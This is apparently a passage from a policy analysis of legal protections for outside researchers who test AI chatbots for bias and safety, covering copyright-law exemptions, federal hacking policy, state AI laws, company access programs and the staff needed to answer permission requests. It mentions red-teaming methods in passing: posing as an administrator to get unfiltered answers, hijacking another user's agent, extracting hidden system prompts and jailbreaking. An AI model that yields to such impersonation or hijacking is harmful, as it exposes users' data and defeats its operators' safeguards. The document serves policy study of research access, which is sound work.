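Researchers who study bias get more from the policy's general rule about terms of service than from its more widely noticed clause about research. Under the general rule, prosecutors may not bring a charge of exceeding authorized access solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public. The Department of Justice says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, a common way to test for discrimination, does not by itself end a user's authorization. Testing a public chatbot that gives loan advice is not very different.

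That rule helps a researcher much less once the operator has expressly withdrawn authorization. The department gives the example of an unambiguous written cease-and-desist letter, and regards the person as unauthorized once they have received and understood it. An automated notice closing one account for breaking a rule is arguably less clear, because it doesn't plainly ban the account's owner. A letter permanently banning the researcher from the service would leave little room for argument.

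Reed's suggestion therefore has a drawback, because a researcher who intends to run the test even if the company refuses may be legally safer not asking. The policy lists written or oral messages among the ways to prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized. A researcher who emails the company, gets a clear refusal and tests the chatbot anyway has created that evidence. The position is less clear if the company declines to approve the study but leaves the researcher's ordinary account open.

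The policy also has limits that apply to every kind of research. It guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the Act's civil provisions, which in most cases require a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (Ahn and Contarino, 2022) warned that security researchers might still face civil liability. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, published by Englund's own law firm, Jenner & Block, described it as unclear how much the department's approach to cases had changed.

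The policy may have changed since 2022. The Department of Justice now keeps the announcement in an archive, under a general notice that information on old web pages may be outdated. The notice does not show that the department has withdrawn the policy. But the department can revise its own manual at any time, so a researcher who plans to rely on the policy should check the current text.

### State AI laws

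Several states have passed laws on advanced AI since 2025 that might have protected outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io drafts standard terms that companies can use to promise researchers legal protection, and one of its founders, Amit Elazari, spoke in favor of the exemption at the 2024 hearing.

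The review found that the bills regulate large developers, requiring them to publish safety frameworks, reduce catastrophic risks, report incidents and, in some states, undergo audits. None of the bills creates an offense for researchers or a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced model.

Disclose.io mainly asked about people who use a model to test some other computer system, so its finding does not fully settle where people who test the model itself stand. But the duties it describes offer those people little. An auditor the developer lets in already has its consent. Most of the bills define catastrophe by a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and biased loan advice would fall far below it. A bank that only runs a chatbot would probably not count as a developer of advanced models. The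 review did not cover other kinds of state law, such as those on discrimination or consumer protection.

In a provision that resembles section 1201, Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. An authorized test therefore falls outside the definition. Disclose.io recommends the wording to other states but observes that a definition is weaker than a safe harbor, because it doesn't stop a developer from treating an authorized test as misuse. The definition also doesn't protect a researcher who has no authorization.

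The laws could make testing slightly harder. Disclose.io infers that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, though they were refusing such requests before the laws existed. If this inference is right, the laws will most affect tests that look like attacks and will hardly affect questions about loans.

### A suspended researcher

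Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that gives loan advice. A researcher describes the same borrower several hundred times, changing only the name and neighborhood, and compares the answers. The company notices the pattern and suspends the researcher's account. The researcher opens another with a new email address and finishes the study.

The table shows how each kind of protection would affect the researcher. In it, one company built the chatbot, runs it and owns the copyright in its software, and any permission dates from before the suspension. The exemption omits the authorization requirement, as NTIA recommended, because the version that supporters drafted would not have covered this researcher. The last column covers a hypothetical act of Congress that would bar section 1201, contract and hacking claims over good-faith testing.

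| | No permission | Individual permission | Standing permission | Section 1201 exemption | Broader statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1201 claim** | Possible, but unlikely to succeed | Removed for the agreed work | Removed for work within the rules | Removed | Removed |
| **Contract claim** | Strong, though damages may be small | Removed if the permission covers a second account | Removed if the promise waives the terms | Unchanged | Removed |
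| **Hacking claim** | Weak after an automated suspension, stronger after an explicit ban | Removed until the company withdraws consent | Removed until the company withdraws the promise | Unchanged | Removed |
| **Loss of the account** | Company can close both accounts | Company can restore the account, and must if it promised to | Depends on whether the promise covers suspensions | Company can close both accounts | Company can close both accounts, unless the statute also requires access |
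| **Limits on publishing** | Any in the terms of service | Any the researcher agreed to | Any in the published rules | Any in the terms, plus the exemption's own condition | Any the statute sets |

The exemption improves the researcher's position only in the first row, where the risk was already low. Perlmutter thought opening a second account was not circumvention, so this researcher has more to fear from the contract and the loss of the account than from section 1201. A researcher who extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions would gain more from the exemption, because the section 1201 risk would be greater.

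Individual permission helps this study most, provided the researcher gets it before starting. The researcher would probably not need a second account, since they could ask a contact at the company to restore the first. A researcher who sought permission only after being suspended would be asking the company to overlook a breach as well as approve a study, and the company would have less reason to agree.

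A standing permission could give much the same protection without anyone having to answer an email, but that depends on its wording. If it covered only security flaws, this researcher would be in the same position as in the first column.

Permission can leave a researcher worse off only in the bottom row. Without permission, only the terms of service restrict what the researcher may publish, although describing the second account in a paper is also a written admission of having opened it. A company that grants permission can set further conditions, such as advance notice of the results. The proposed exemption set a mild condition, that researchers use what they learned "primarily to promote the trustworthiness of the AI system." An ordinary academic paper on bias would almost certainly meet it, and the company would have no say.

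Only the broader statute would remove all three claims when the company has refused permission. Even then, the researcher could face other claims, such as fraud, and the company could close the account. The Librarian could not adopt this statute through the triennial rulemaking. In an article about the 2024 proceeding, NTIA agreed with the Librarian that section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies."

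If the company were a bank using another firm's model, the permissions in the table would protect the researcher less. The bank could waive its own contract and hacking claims, but not a section 1201 claim by the model's owner. The exemption and the broader statute would apply against both companies.

### Whether removing one liability matters

Englund objected at the hearing that if fear of breaching a company's terms was killing projects, "nothing else is going to matter." The table supports his point about what an exemption covers, but whether nothing else matters depends on how researchers decide which risks to take.

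Researchers might add the risks together. Suppose a lab would drop a study if its expected costs came to more than $10,000, where an expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The lab puts the contract risk at $5,000, the risk of losing its accounts at $3,000 and the section 1201 risk at $3,000. The total is $11,000, so the lab drops the study. An exemption would remove the section 1201 risk and reduce the total to $8,000, so the study would go ahead even though the contract risk had not changed.

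If the contract risk alone were $12,000, the lab would drop the study with or without an exemption, and Englund would be right. If the section 1201 risk were only $100, he would be nearly right, because an exemption would save only studies whose other costs came within $100 of the lab's limit. These figures are invented, but in general, the smaller the section 1201 risk, the fewer studies an exemption can save.

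That risk is hard to estimate because the chance of losing may be small but the award large. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of any loss. If a court counted only the opening of the second account, the researcher would owe at most $2,500. If it counted each of 1,000 prompts, the minimum would be $200,000, and even a 1 percent chance of that is an expected cost of $2,000. A court may reduce the award if the violator had no reason to think the conduct was illegal. A researcher who had read Perlmutter's recommendation could plausibly argue this.

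NTIA had a precedent for treating the risks separately. The exemption for security research used to require compliance with every other applicable law, so a researcher who broke a minor, unrelated rule could lose the exemption and face a much larger penalty under section 1201. In 2021 the Register agreed with the Justice Department that this requirement harmed research. NTIA argued for treating user agreements the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the minor violations were often accidental, whereas a researcher who opens a second account usually knows that the terms forbid it. But the 2021 decision does show that the Register had accepted that section 1201 can deter people who already face some other liability.

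Longpre's description of his MIT lab also fits the idea that researchers add up risks, since the lab feared that a second account would increase its liability. He did not say which law the lab had in mind, so his description does not show that an exemption would have changed the lab's decision.

Englund's objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is probably close to the truth for a researcher who only wants to open a second account. It is also a better argument for Reed's phone call than for leaving things as they were, because if the contract stops the research, only the company that wrote it can waive it without an act of Congress.

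## The argument for contacting the company first

Only the company can waive its own terms of service, but Reed and his allies had other reasons for wanting researchers to contact it before a test. Nobody set them all out in one place, but together, remarks by Reed, Englund and Perlmutter make a better case than the line about a phone call suggests. An operator can't tell an unannounced tester from an attacker. Testing uses computing power that somebody pays for, and some tests put other users at risk. The operator can offer help that no regulation provides. And if researchers can easily reach people in the industry, an agreement should be much quicker than a rulemaking held every three years.

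These points could support the conclusion that researchers should normally contact a company before testing its system, which few people at the hearing would have disputed. They could also support a much stronger conclusion, that researchers who can make contact don't need legal protection for testing without permission. The objection that the exemption is unnecessary because researchers can email the company depends on this stronger conclusion.

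### Telling a tester from an attacker

Reed, who used to defend computer systems, says in the U.S. Copyright Office transcript that he would have been "remiss" in that job if he had not put up every possible barrier. He also says it is good practice to block a banned person who returns with the same credit card or email address.

Geiger's own account of testing methods supports Reed's argument. Some researchers get past guardrails by posing as administrators to get unfiltered answers. An intruder could type the same words, and the company's logs record the text, the account and the payment card, but not the reason for the attempt. In February 2026, OpenAI described the same difficulty in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced a program for security specialists. Its example was a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone defending the code or someone attacking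 it.

Advance notice would help both sides. The company would not waste time investigating a harmless test, the researcher would be less likely to lose an account halfway through, and each would know whom to call if something went wrong.

Reed also worried that a rival firm could claim to be checking a system for bias, collect the answers and train its own model on them. Geiger replied that someone building a commercial product would probably fall outside an exemption limited "solely" to good-faith research. That addresses the legal point, but it doesn't help an operator spot the rival during the test.

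An email doesn't help much either, since rivals and attackers can send polite emails too. A company can use notice to tell researchers from other people only if it checks who sent it. The token Reed had asked about would have done more to identify researchers, because the developer of the underlying model would have issued it to those acting in good faith. He wasn't sure how this would work, but said that without it companies would "throw everything against the wall" to keep people out.

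Geiger called that response "appropriate," since an exemption would have left operators free to block whomever they liked. This answers the complaint that an exemption would leave companies defenseless. A company that mistakes a researcher for an attacker needs to be able to close the account, but it doesn't need to be able to sue under section 1201 after learning of the mistake. If the person was an attacker, an exemption for good-faith research would not apply.

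The difficulty also depends on the kind of test. Several hundred questions about loans from one account may look like automated use, but not much like a break-in. In bias testing, the harder problem is deciding what the results mean. Reed said that in security testing the question is simple: "Did I get root or not?" (Root is full control of a machine.) Whether an answer is biased can depend on the reader's culture and location and, in health care, on how physicians write their records.

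He was explaining why companies restrict programs that pay for reports of bias, but his point also supports early contact. A security tester can usually report a flaw that the company's engineers can reproduce, while a bias tester may report a statistic that the company disputes. The two sides might avoid that dispute by agreeing beforehand on what to measure.

This is a good reason to talk to the company, but not to require its consent. If people disagree about what counts as bias, the company is a party to the disagreement and has something to lose. Amit Elazari, who spoke for OpenPolicy, argued that research on bias particularly needs testers from different backgrounds. Some results are also less subjective than Reed implied. If a chatbot recommends a higher interest rate when only the borrower's name changes, anyone can recalculate the difference, even if people disagree about its cause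 or importance.

### Computing costs and other users

Englund said that limits on requests and on the number of accounts divide a service's capacity among its customers, so a person who gets around them may be "taking scarce resources away from other users." Longpre replied that the researchers he knew had paid for their accounts, used the systems in the ordinary way, and were not "shirking costs the company has."

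Both could be right about different testers. A researcher who pays for each request is an ordinary customer paying the price the operator set. Researchers who run automated tests on free accounts or flat-rate monthly subscriptions may use far more computing power than they pay for.

Perlmutter had reservations about NTIA's proposal to let researchers work on servers they "have no legal right to access," partly because of the cost. The U.S. Copyright Office recommendation says the costs to operators "may not be trivial in the case of high-volume generative AI inference," meaning running a model to produce answers. Perlmutter would also have had to consider the risk of abuse and whether the added costs would make it harder for companies to offer the public free or cheap services.

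She did not estimate the costs, which depend almost entirely on the number of questions. If each answer cost the operator one cent, an illustrative figure, a study that asked 1,000 questions would cost it $10, while 5,000 testers who each asked 100,000 questions on free accounts would cost it $5 million. It therefore makes sense to contact the company before a very large test, but hardly before a small one.

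Perlmutter's concern about cost is also hard to reconcile with her finding that the usual testing methods are probably not circumvention. If she was right, section 1201 isn't holding down the cost of such testing now, and an exemption wouldn't increase it much. At most, it might encourage people who mistook it for permission. Her concern would be stronger for any high-volume method that section 1201 does forbid.

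Risk to other users is a better reason for contact, especially when the system being tested is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. CyberScoop reported that researchers combined several vulnerabilities with a known technique for hijacking agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. With the company's help, testers can try such an attack on a test account. A tester who tried it on the live service without telling the company might get into a stranger's email. A study that asks a chatbot about invented borrowers poses almost none of this risk.

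### What only the operator can provide

The strongest argument for contact is probably that the operator can help. In the same article, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to keep GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping anyone make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute several things that no change to section 1201 could have provided: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring.

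Contact can also bring more ordinary help. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted testers get free access to a special version of a model to attack. A cooperative employee could also warn a researcher that a model was about to change mid-study.

But this argument for contact doesn't count against an exemption, because a researcher with an exemption could still ask for a higher limit or an unfiltered model. The exemption might even make the company more likely to agree. If a researcher could lawfully do part of the work without consent, the company would have a reason to offer better access in return for notice. The company could prevent the work by not replying if the researcher wouldn't dare start without consent.

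### Reaching the right person, and how quickly

Reed was right that people at the hearing had contacts in the industry, but Longpre pointed out that the special permissions usually go to "elite labs" and organizations that already have connections with the companies. He said most other people are left uncertain or never hear back.

Later examples fit his description. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, reported that Anthropic had recently given employee-level access to one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organization well known in AI safety.

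Anthropic's rules for outside researchers explicitly favor those who know someone at the company. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* explains that people who receive free credits through the program must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, even when testing its safeguards. But an Anthropic employee who already works closely with a researcher can start an internal approval process. If it succeeds, Anthropic labels the researcher's account accordingly. The label is the closest thing to Reed's token for people who test the model itself. A graduate student who knows nobody at Anthropic can't get it this way, but can apply to the bug bounty if the research is about jailbreaking (wording requests to defeat a model's safeguards).

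Reed's claim about speed is easier to accept. The last rulemaking took 16 months, from its opening in June 2023 to Perlmutter's recommendation. A researcher who gets a helpful reply within a week is much better off than one who waits for the government.

An exemption takes a long time to get, but it then covers everyone who meets its conditions for three years. An individual permission covers only one researcher and one company, so the next researcher has to start again. Comparing how long the two take also assumes that the company replies, and Longpre's lab never got a reply. Separately, companies may not have enough staff to answer everyone.

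### Identity checks in 2026

In 2024 Reed could only speculate about a token. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had something like it for cybersecurity, because their models had become good enough at hacking that the companies no longer wanted to give everyone the same access.

According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for wide release that April and gave it to only about 40 organizations. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its program if they passed verification. In August, OpenAI added two levels of access because it expected attackers to increasingly use AI "at unprecedented speed and scale," sometimes without human direction, as it warned in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak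 With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes Daybreak Blue as the entry point for most companies' security teams. Daybreak Red is more restricted and is for specialist work such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

Applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must do more than contact the company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of identity checks that banks run on new customers. OpenAI also looks at other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. Since September 1, 2026, members have also needed a passkey, a login credential that in this case is stored on a physical device. Members without one return to ordinary access.

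Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (dated October 6, 2026) asks individuals for a physical photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. Most participants must also let the company retain their data. Individuals can get only the lowest of three tiers, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days. The higher tiers, which cover authorized penetration testing, are for organizations. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

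The passkey points to a weakness in the token idea. A credential that relaxes a system's safeguards is worth stealing, so the operator has to know who is logging in as well as who applied. Even so, OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organizations, that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

These programs support Reed. They suggest that operators struggle to judge people by their requests alone, as he said, and that a company can build a token when it has enough reason to. They are also fairer than relying on an acquaintance, because a stranger with a passport and a paid account can apply.

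But these programs do very little for a researcher who wants to test a loan chatbot for racial bias, because they are mainly for people who use a model to examine some other system. A help page, also titled *Trusted Access for Cyber*, says members may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test, and that OpenAI's usage policies still apply. So the researcher would need the chatbot operator's permission before the program could help.

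The programs are also a poor fit for studying how a chatbot treats ordinary borrowers. Their main benefit is that the model refuses fewer requests, but a researcher doing this work needs to see the same refusals and filters that borrowers see. The researcher also needs a promise that the company won't close the account. Anthropic's labeled account is closer to that, because it comes with an exemption from the usage policy.

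Passing an identity check doesn't bring legal protection either. OpenAI's terms for organizations in its cyber program let it pursue every legal remedy. If a customer uses its special access in a way that breaks those terms and a third party has to be paid, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses without the usual limits on its liability. A verified organization could therefore owe OpenAI more than an ordinary customer would.

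Some honest applicants will also fail verification. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who had been refused quoted the company's support staff as saying that the program "does not support retries or appeals." This is only one complaint, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. But as more legitimate testers get verified, those who aren't are likely to look more suspicious, and an operator may reasonably treat an unverified person who probes its safeguards more harshly in 2026 than it did in 2024. This strengthens the case for contacting the company first, but also makes legal protection more valuable to anyone who asked and was turned away.

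### Notice without permission

Reed conflates telling a company about a test with getting its consent. Most of his reasons support only telling the company. If the company knows who the researcher is, which account they will use and when the work will start, it can distinguish them from an attacker, plan for the extra load and warn them against anything that might hurt other users. It can do all this without approving of the study. It has to agree only if the researcher wants something extra, such as a higher limit or a promise not to close the account.

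The stronger conclusion, that contact makes legal protection unnecessary, depends mainly on the claims about reaching people and getting quick answers, which are weaker for researchers without connections. It also depends on an assumption Reed never stated, that companies will usually say yes. Longpre told the Office that companies sometimes don't want anyone looking into how their models produce bias. Josh Harguess of Cranium AI, an AI security company, said that organizations with their own testing teams sometimes forbid outsiders to do the same work. A researcher could reach such a company quickly and still be refused.

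An exemption could require notice without requiring consent. Weiss's petition proposed that researchers engage with developers about any bias they found. The Librarian could in principle require that contact before testing starts, at least for tests that are very large or might affect other users, and still protect a researcher from a section 1201 claim if the company refused. Reed would get the warning he wanted. The company could still close the researcher's account, though, and a clear refusal could count against the researcher under the federal hacking law.

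## Whether companies can answer thousands of researchers

Companies may not answer researchers who ask to test their chatbots. OpenAI did not answer when Longpre's lab wrote to it. At the 2024 hearing, two supporters of the exemption expected this to happen often. Longpre thought the companies had too few people to read their mail, and Geiger thought there were too many operators for researchers to negotiate with each one.

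These claims need different evidence. A company with too few people can hire more, so Longpre's claim could have been true in 2024 and false a year later. But hiring at one company does little for a researcher who needs consent from fifty companies, so Geiger's claim could hold even if every large AI company answered researchers' emails the same day.

### How many people read the requests

Longpre's estimate of "maybe one or two people" is hard to check, because there seems to be no public count of the staff at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic who answer outside researchers.

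He did have some indirect evidence. In the U.S. Copyright Office transcript, he says he knew of "many, many top tier researchers" who had applied to company programs and received no reply. Six weeks before the hearing, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had suggested in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies might be "backlogged with applications from researchers" and had put few resources into reading them. They offered this only as a possible explanation, based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and warned that their sample was skewed toward people who had chosen to do safety research.

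A researcher whose email goes unanswered can't tell whether the company is short of staff or is one of those that, according to Longpre, don't want outsiders looking for bias. Hiring more staff would fix only the shortage.

The broadest recent evidence concerns reports of flaws, not requests for permission to look for them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities and found that 36 percent had no public reporting channel. Only 8 percent of the companies that provide models lacked one, compared with 68 percent of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. A researcher who wants to report a flaw to a large model developer will therefore usually find an address, but it is unclear whether anyone there has time to deal with the reports.

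Of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 65 percent gave a specific response time. Among the other policies the share was 31 percent, and the promises ranged from "within 90 days" to a reply as soon as possible. Piao and colleagues studied these promises and did not measure actual response times. They do mention an older case in which a team led by Boucher reported the same text-encoding flaw in several companies' commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

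OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programs suggest that a large company can process many applicants when it wants to. These programs mainly check who the applicants are and what kind of work they do, which should take less time than judging a proposed study. Still, given these programs, it seems unlikely that such a company could provide only one or two overworked people.

### A rough calculation

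The figures in this example are invented to illustrate how much staff the work might take. Suppose 2,000 researchers each send one operator two requests a year, and each request takes three hours of staff time to read the proposal, ask a question or two, check with a lawyer or engineer, and write a reply. The operator would need 12,000 hours of staff time a year, or about seven employees working 1,800 hours each.

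Two people have 3,600 hours a year between them, so they can deal with 1,200 of the 4,000 requests. The backlog grows by 2,800 a year and reaches 8,400 after three years. The same two people would then need seven more years to clear it, even if no new requests arrived.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Requests a year | Hours needed | Staff needed | Requests two people leave unanswered |
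|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original figures** | 4,000 | 12,000 | 6.7 | 2,800 |
| **Half an hour per request** | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
| **Ten hours per request** | 4,000 | 40,000 | 22.2 | 3,640 |
| **200 researchers** | 400 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **10,000 researchers** | 20,000 | 60,000 | 33.3 | 18,800 |

Two people can keep up with the original 4,000 requests only if they spend less than 54 minutes on each. That is plausible for a short study of a chatbot's ordinary answers, but much less plausible for a test that might affect other users or one for which the researcher wants a written waiver of the terms of service.

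The number of researchers is harder to guess. Longpre spoke of thousands, but if Perlmutter was right that the usual testing methods are probably not circumvention, most of them have no need to write to companies about section 1201. Only researchers who expect to break an operator's terms, or who plan something riskier such as extracting a system prompt, would have a strong reason to ask, and there might be only a few hundred of them. But if it became normal to follow Reed's advice and contact the company first, nearly all researchers would write.

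If each person cost $300,000 a year, which is also an invented figure, seven people would cost $2.1 million and 34 people about $10 million. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford either. If such a company doesn't answer its mail, that is mostly because it has chosen other priorities. Longpre's estimate is a good reason not to rely on contact until the company has hired the people, but it doesn't show that contact can never work.

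### Reports written with AI

The calculation assumes that the effort of writing a request keeps the number of requests down. Since 2024, AI has made it much easier to write a long, technical message to a stranger. The effect is well documented at curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and most other connected devices. A small team maintains it and accepts security reports from anyone.

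curl used to pay for these reports. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, the project ended the payments in January 2026 because it was getting too much "slop," meaning worthless reports that people had produced with AI. By spring the slop had almost disappeared, but a larger number of good reports had replaced it. curl was getting more than one a day by late May, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post by Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

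The reports also came in bursts. Stenberg told the project's mailing list in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that 18 had arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday in May. Two years earlier, curl had received that many in two months. An annual average does not show such bursts. If an operator received 18 requests for permission in one day and each took three hours, two people would need more than three working days to answer them, even if no others came in.

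curl eventually closed the desk. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would handle no vulnerability reports in July, and that its security email address would be "a dead end." One person apparently wrote to his private address anyway. Stenberg (2026) ignored the message and later called the month possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Before the break, someone had reminded the team of a rule that it must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He answered that it could ignore them, and that another body could step in if necessary. Companies that paid curl for support noticed no difference, because he had promised to stay in touch with them.

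The reports resumed in August. Since October 26, curl has asked people to file all but the most serious ones in public, where volunteers can help with them. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project lacked the "bandwidth, manpower or even will" to handle an endless stream at this pace. Ten days after the change, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email. The maintainers spent days on them, and confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one was wrong.

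Larger projects have had similar trouble. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several of them, told a security mailing list in April that "our processes are bursting at the seams" (*Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026).

The curl figures don't show how long OpenAI would take to answer a researcher. An AI company has far more money than curl, and a request for permission needs only a decision, while someone has to verify a reported flaw, write a fix and publish an explanation. But the figures do suggest that "two requests a year" may be too low. A researcher can now have an AI system write a detailed proposal for each of a hundred operators in an afternoon. If each of the 2,000 researchers sent an operator ten requests a year, that operator would need 33 people instead of seven.

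They also show that when a sensible team can't keep up, it shuts out strangers but keeps talking to people it already knows, and is happier for it. A researcher who needed such a team's consent in July would have had to wait until August, while an exemption would have stayed in force throughout.

### Researchers multiplied by operators

Even a well-staffed company can consent only to tests of its own systems, so researchers would need a separate agreement with each operator, whereas a legal exemption is a single rule however many researchers and operators there are. If 2,000 researchers each wanted to test five operators' chatbots, they would need 10,000 agreements. Few would want to test 50, but if they all did, they would need 100,000, and each new operator would add another 2,000.

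The problem is worst for studies that compare systems. Suppose a researcher wants to put the same questions about loans to 12 banks' chatbots, and each bank has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. On average, nine or ten will agree, but the chance that all 12 will is only about 7 percent. The researcher can publish a comparison with gaps in it, but the banks that refused may differ from those that agreed.

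Geiger gave the hearing an example that makes the count larger. An online shop licenses a generative model and puts a copy on its site. The model's developer may have a research program or pay for reports of bias, but the shop may do neither. Geiger said the copy could "yield unique results" because of the technical environment around it, so a researcher can't always study the developer's own chatbot instead.

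Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to recommend extended warranties, and the chatbot presses them hardest on customers who write in broken English. The model developer's testers wouldn't find this because they have never seen the shop's instructions, and the shop wouldn't find it unless it thought to look. An outside researcher could find it with a few hundred messages, but might need consent from both companies. The developer could agree in advance to good-faith tests of every copy of its model. That would deal with its own section 1201 claim at every shop, but each shop would still have its own software and terms of service.

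A shop is also a bad place to send the request. If 50 researchers each wrote to it twice a year, the work would take 300 hours, or two months of one employee's time, and the employee would probably know little about how the model works. The survey by Piao and colleagues found 36 percent with no reporting channel, but it left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their website. The share is presumably higher among shops like this one.

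Even companies whose main product is AI may publish little about the finished product. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30 leading AI agents studied. The other developers may well have tested their agents privately, but an outsider can't tell what they tested, and so can't easily judge which tests are still worth asking to run.

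Some operators are hard to find. Geiger said in 2024 that AI systems were "decentralizing rapidly" and that nobody was sure where some of the companies running them were located. A researcher can't get consent from an operator who lists no address, but an exemption would apply even if nobody could identify the operator. The practical benefit of an exemption may be modest in these cases, since an operator who hides is perhaps less likely to sue in an American court. But the researcher can't be sure of that, and the company that owns the copyright in the software may be willing to sue.

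Amit Elazari, the Disclose.io co-founder, told the Office that it was "very much unrealistic even in security" to expect industry to provide such consents on its own. Federal agencies had promoted the group's standard wording, but adoption was still not broad. Her experience is better evidence than a hypothetical count of agreements, because these companies only had to copy a text and didn't have to negotiate.

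### Subjects and languages

Longpre listed uses such as law, medicine and education, and each needs someone who can recognize a bad answer. A pharmacist can see that a dose is dangerous for a child, and a lawyer can see that a filing deadline comes from the wrong state. A teacher is more likely than either to notice that an explanation will confuse a nine-year-old. An AI company could hire a few people from each profession, but it would have trouble hiring enough to cover every specialty, legal system and age group.

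This also makes the requests slower to judge. An employee who knows about computer security can decide fairly quickly whether a proposed attack is safe to run, but may have no idea whether the questions in a study of advice on childhood epilepsy are sensible. The company can send the proposal to an expert, which takes more than three hours, or it can stop judging quality and check only whether studies might harm anyone. Checking only for harm would be much faster, and it would be enough, since an exemption wouldn't have required anyone to approve a study's design either.

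Testing in more languages requires even more testers. A team that tests medical answers in English can't tell whether the answers in Amharic are wrong, or correct but insulting. The research Longpre mentioned at the hearing found more bias, toxic content and misinformation in other languages than in English. One of the studies Longpre and colleagues cited, a 2023 paper by Yong and others, concerned "low resource" languages, which have relatively little text to train a model on. These findings describe the models of 2023 and early 2024, and companies may have narrowed the gap since, though a company that tests mainly in English would be slow to learn whether it had.

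Four subjects in 20 languages make 80 combinations, and few teams could handle more than two or three. Many of the people best placed to do the work live far from the companies' offices and have never met anyone who works there, so Reed's list of contacts at Microsoft and Google would help them least.

A company could give all 80 teams the same answer, so they may not need 80 separate negotiations. But the demand for many independent testers comes from the number of ways people use these systems, so companies can't meet it by running a few excellent studies of their own.

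### Ways to reduce the work

Defenders of Reed's suggestion could say that nobody proposed thousands of separate negotiations, and that a standard form would be enough. This is a strong reply to the staffing claim, because if a form cut the time per request from three hours to half an hour, two people could handle 7,200 requests a year, well above the 4,000 in the calculation. Researchers could state on the form which system they want to test, how many questions they will send, from which account, and whether the test might involve anyone else's data.

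Forms are less reliable when applicants have a reason to lie. LWN reported that the curl project began asking people whether they had used AI to write their reports. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. The project also tried banning people, but they could open new accounts the next day, as researchers do with chatbots. An operator that asked applicants whether they worked for a competitor would have the same difficulty getting honest answers. It could also check identities, but that would take longer and exclude some honest people.

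A shared desk serving many companies would reduce the repetition. A researcher could submit one proposal, and the desk would send it to the companies concerned. With 2,000 researchers and 50 companies, 2,050 connections to the desk would replace up to 100,000 separate ones. But unless the companies let the desk decide for them, it could only forward the proposal, and each company's lawyers would still have to read it. The desk would also attract many badly written requests.

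Longpre and colleagues had proposed a way to share the work. Companies would let trusted universities and nonprofit groups decide which researchers to admit, and could trace each institution's use of the model through its access keys. The institution would answer for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for data on its social media users. If 100 institutions divided the 2,000 researchers evenly, each would oversee 20. At two requests per researcher a year and three hours per request, each institution would spend 120 hours a year on each operator its researchers want to test.

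The leading critic of having researchers call companies had co-written a plan for granting permission on a large scale. The two positions are consistent because he had objected to companies answering each researcher individually, which the plan wouldn't require. But the plan requires companies to give up some control over who tests their systems. The paper acknowledged that companies might choose very few partners or leave out the more critical ones. Researchers without the backing of a university or nonprofit group would also need another route.

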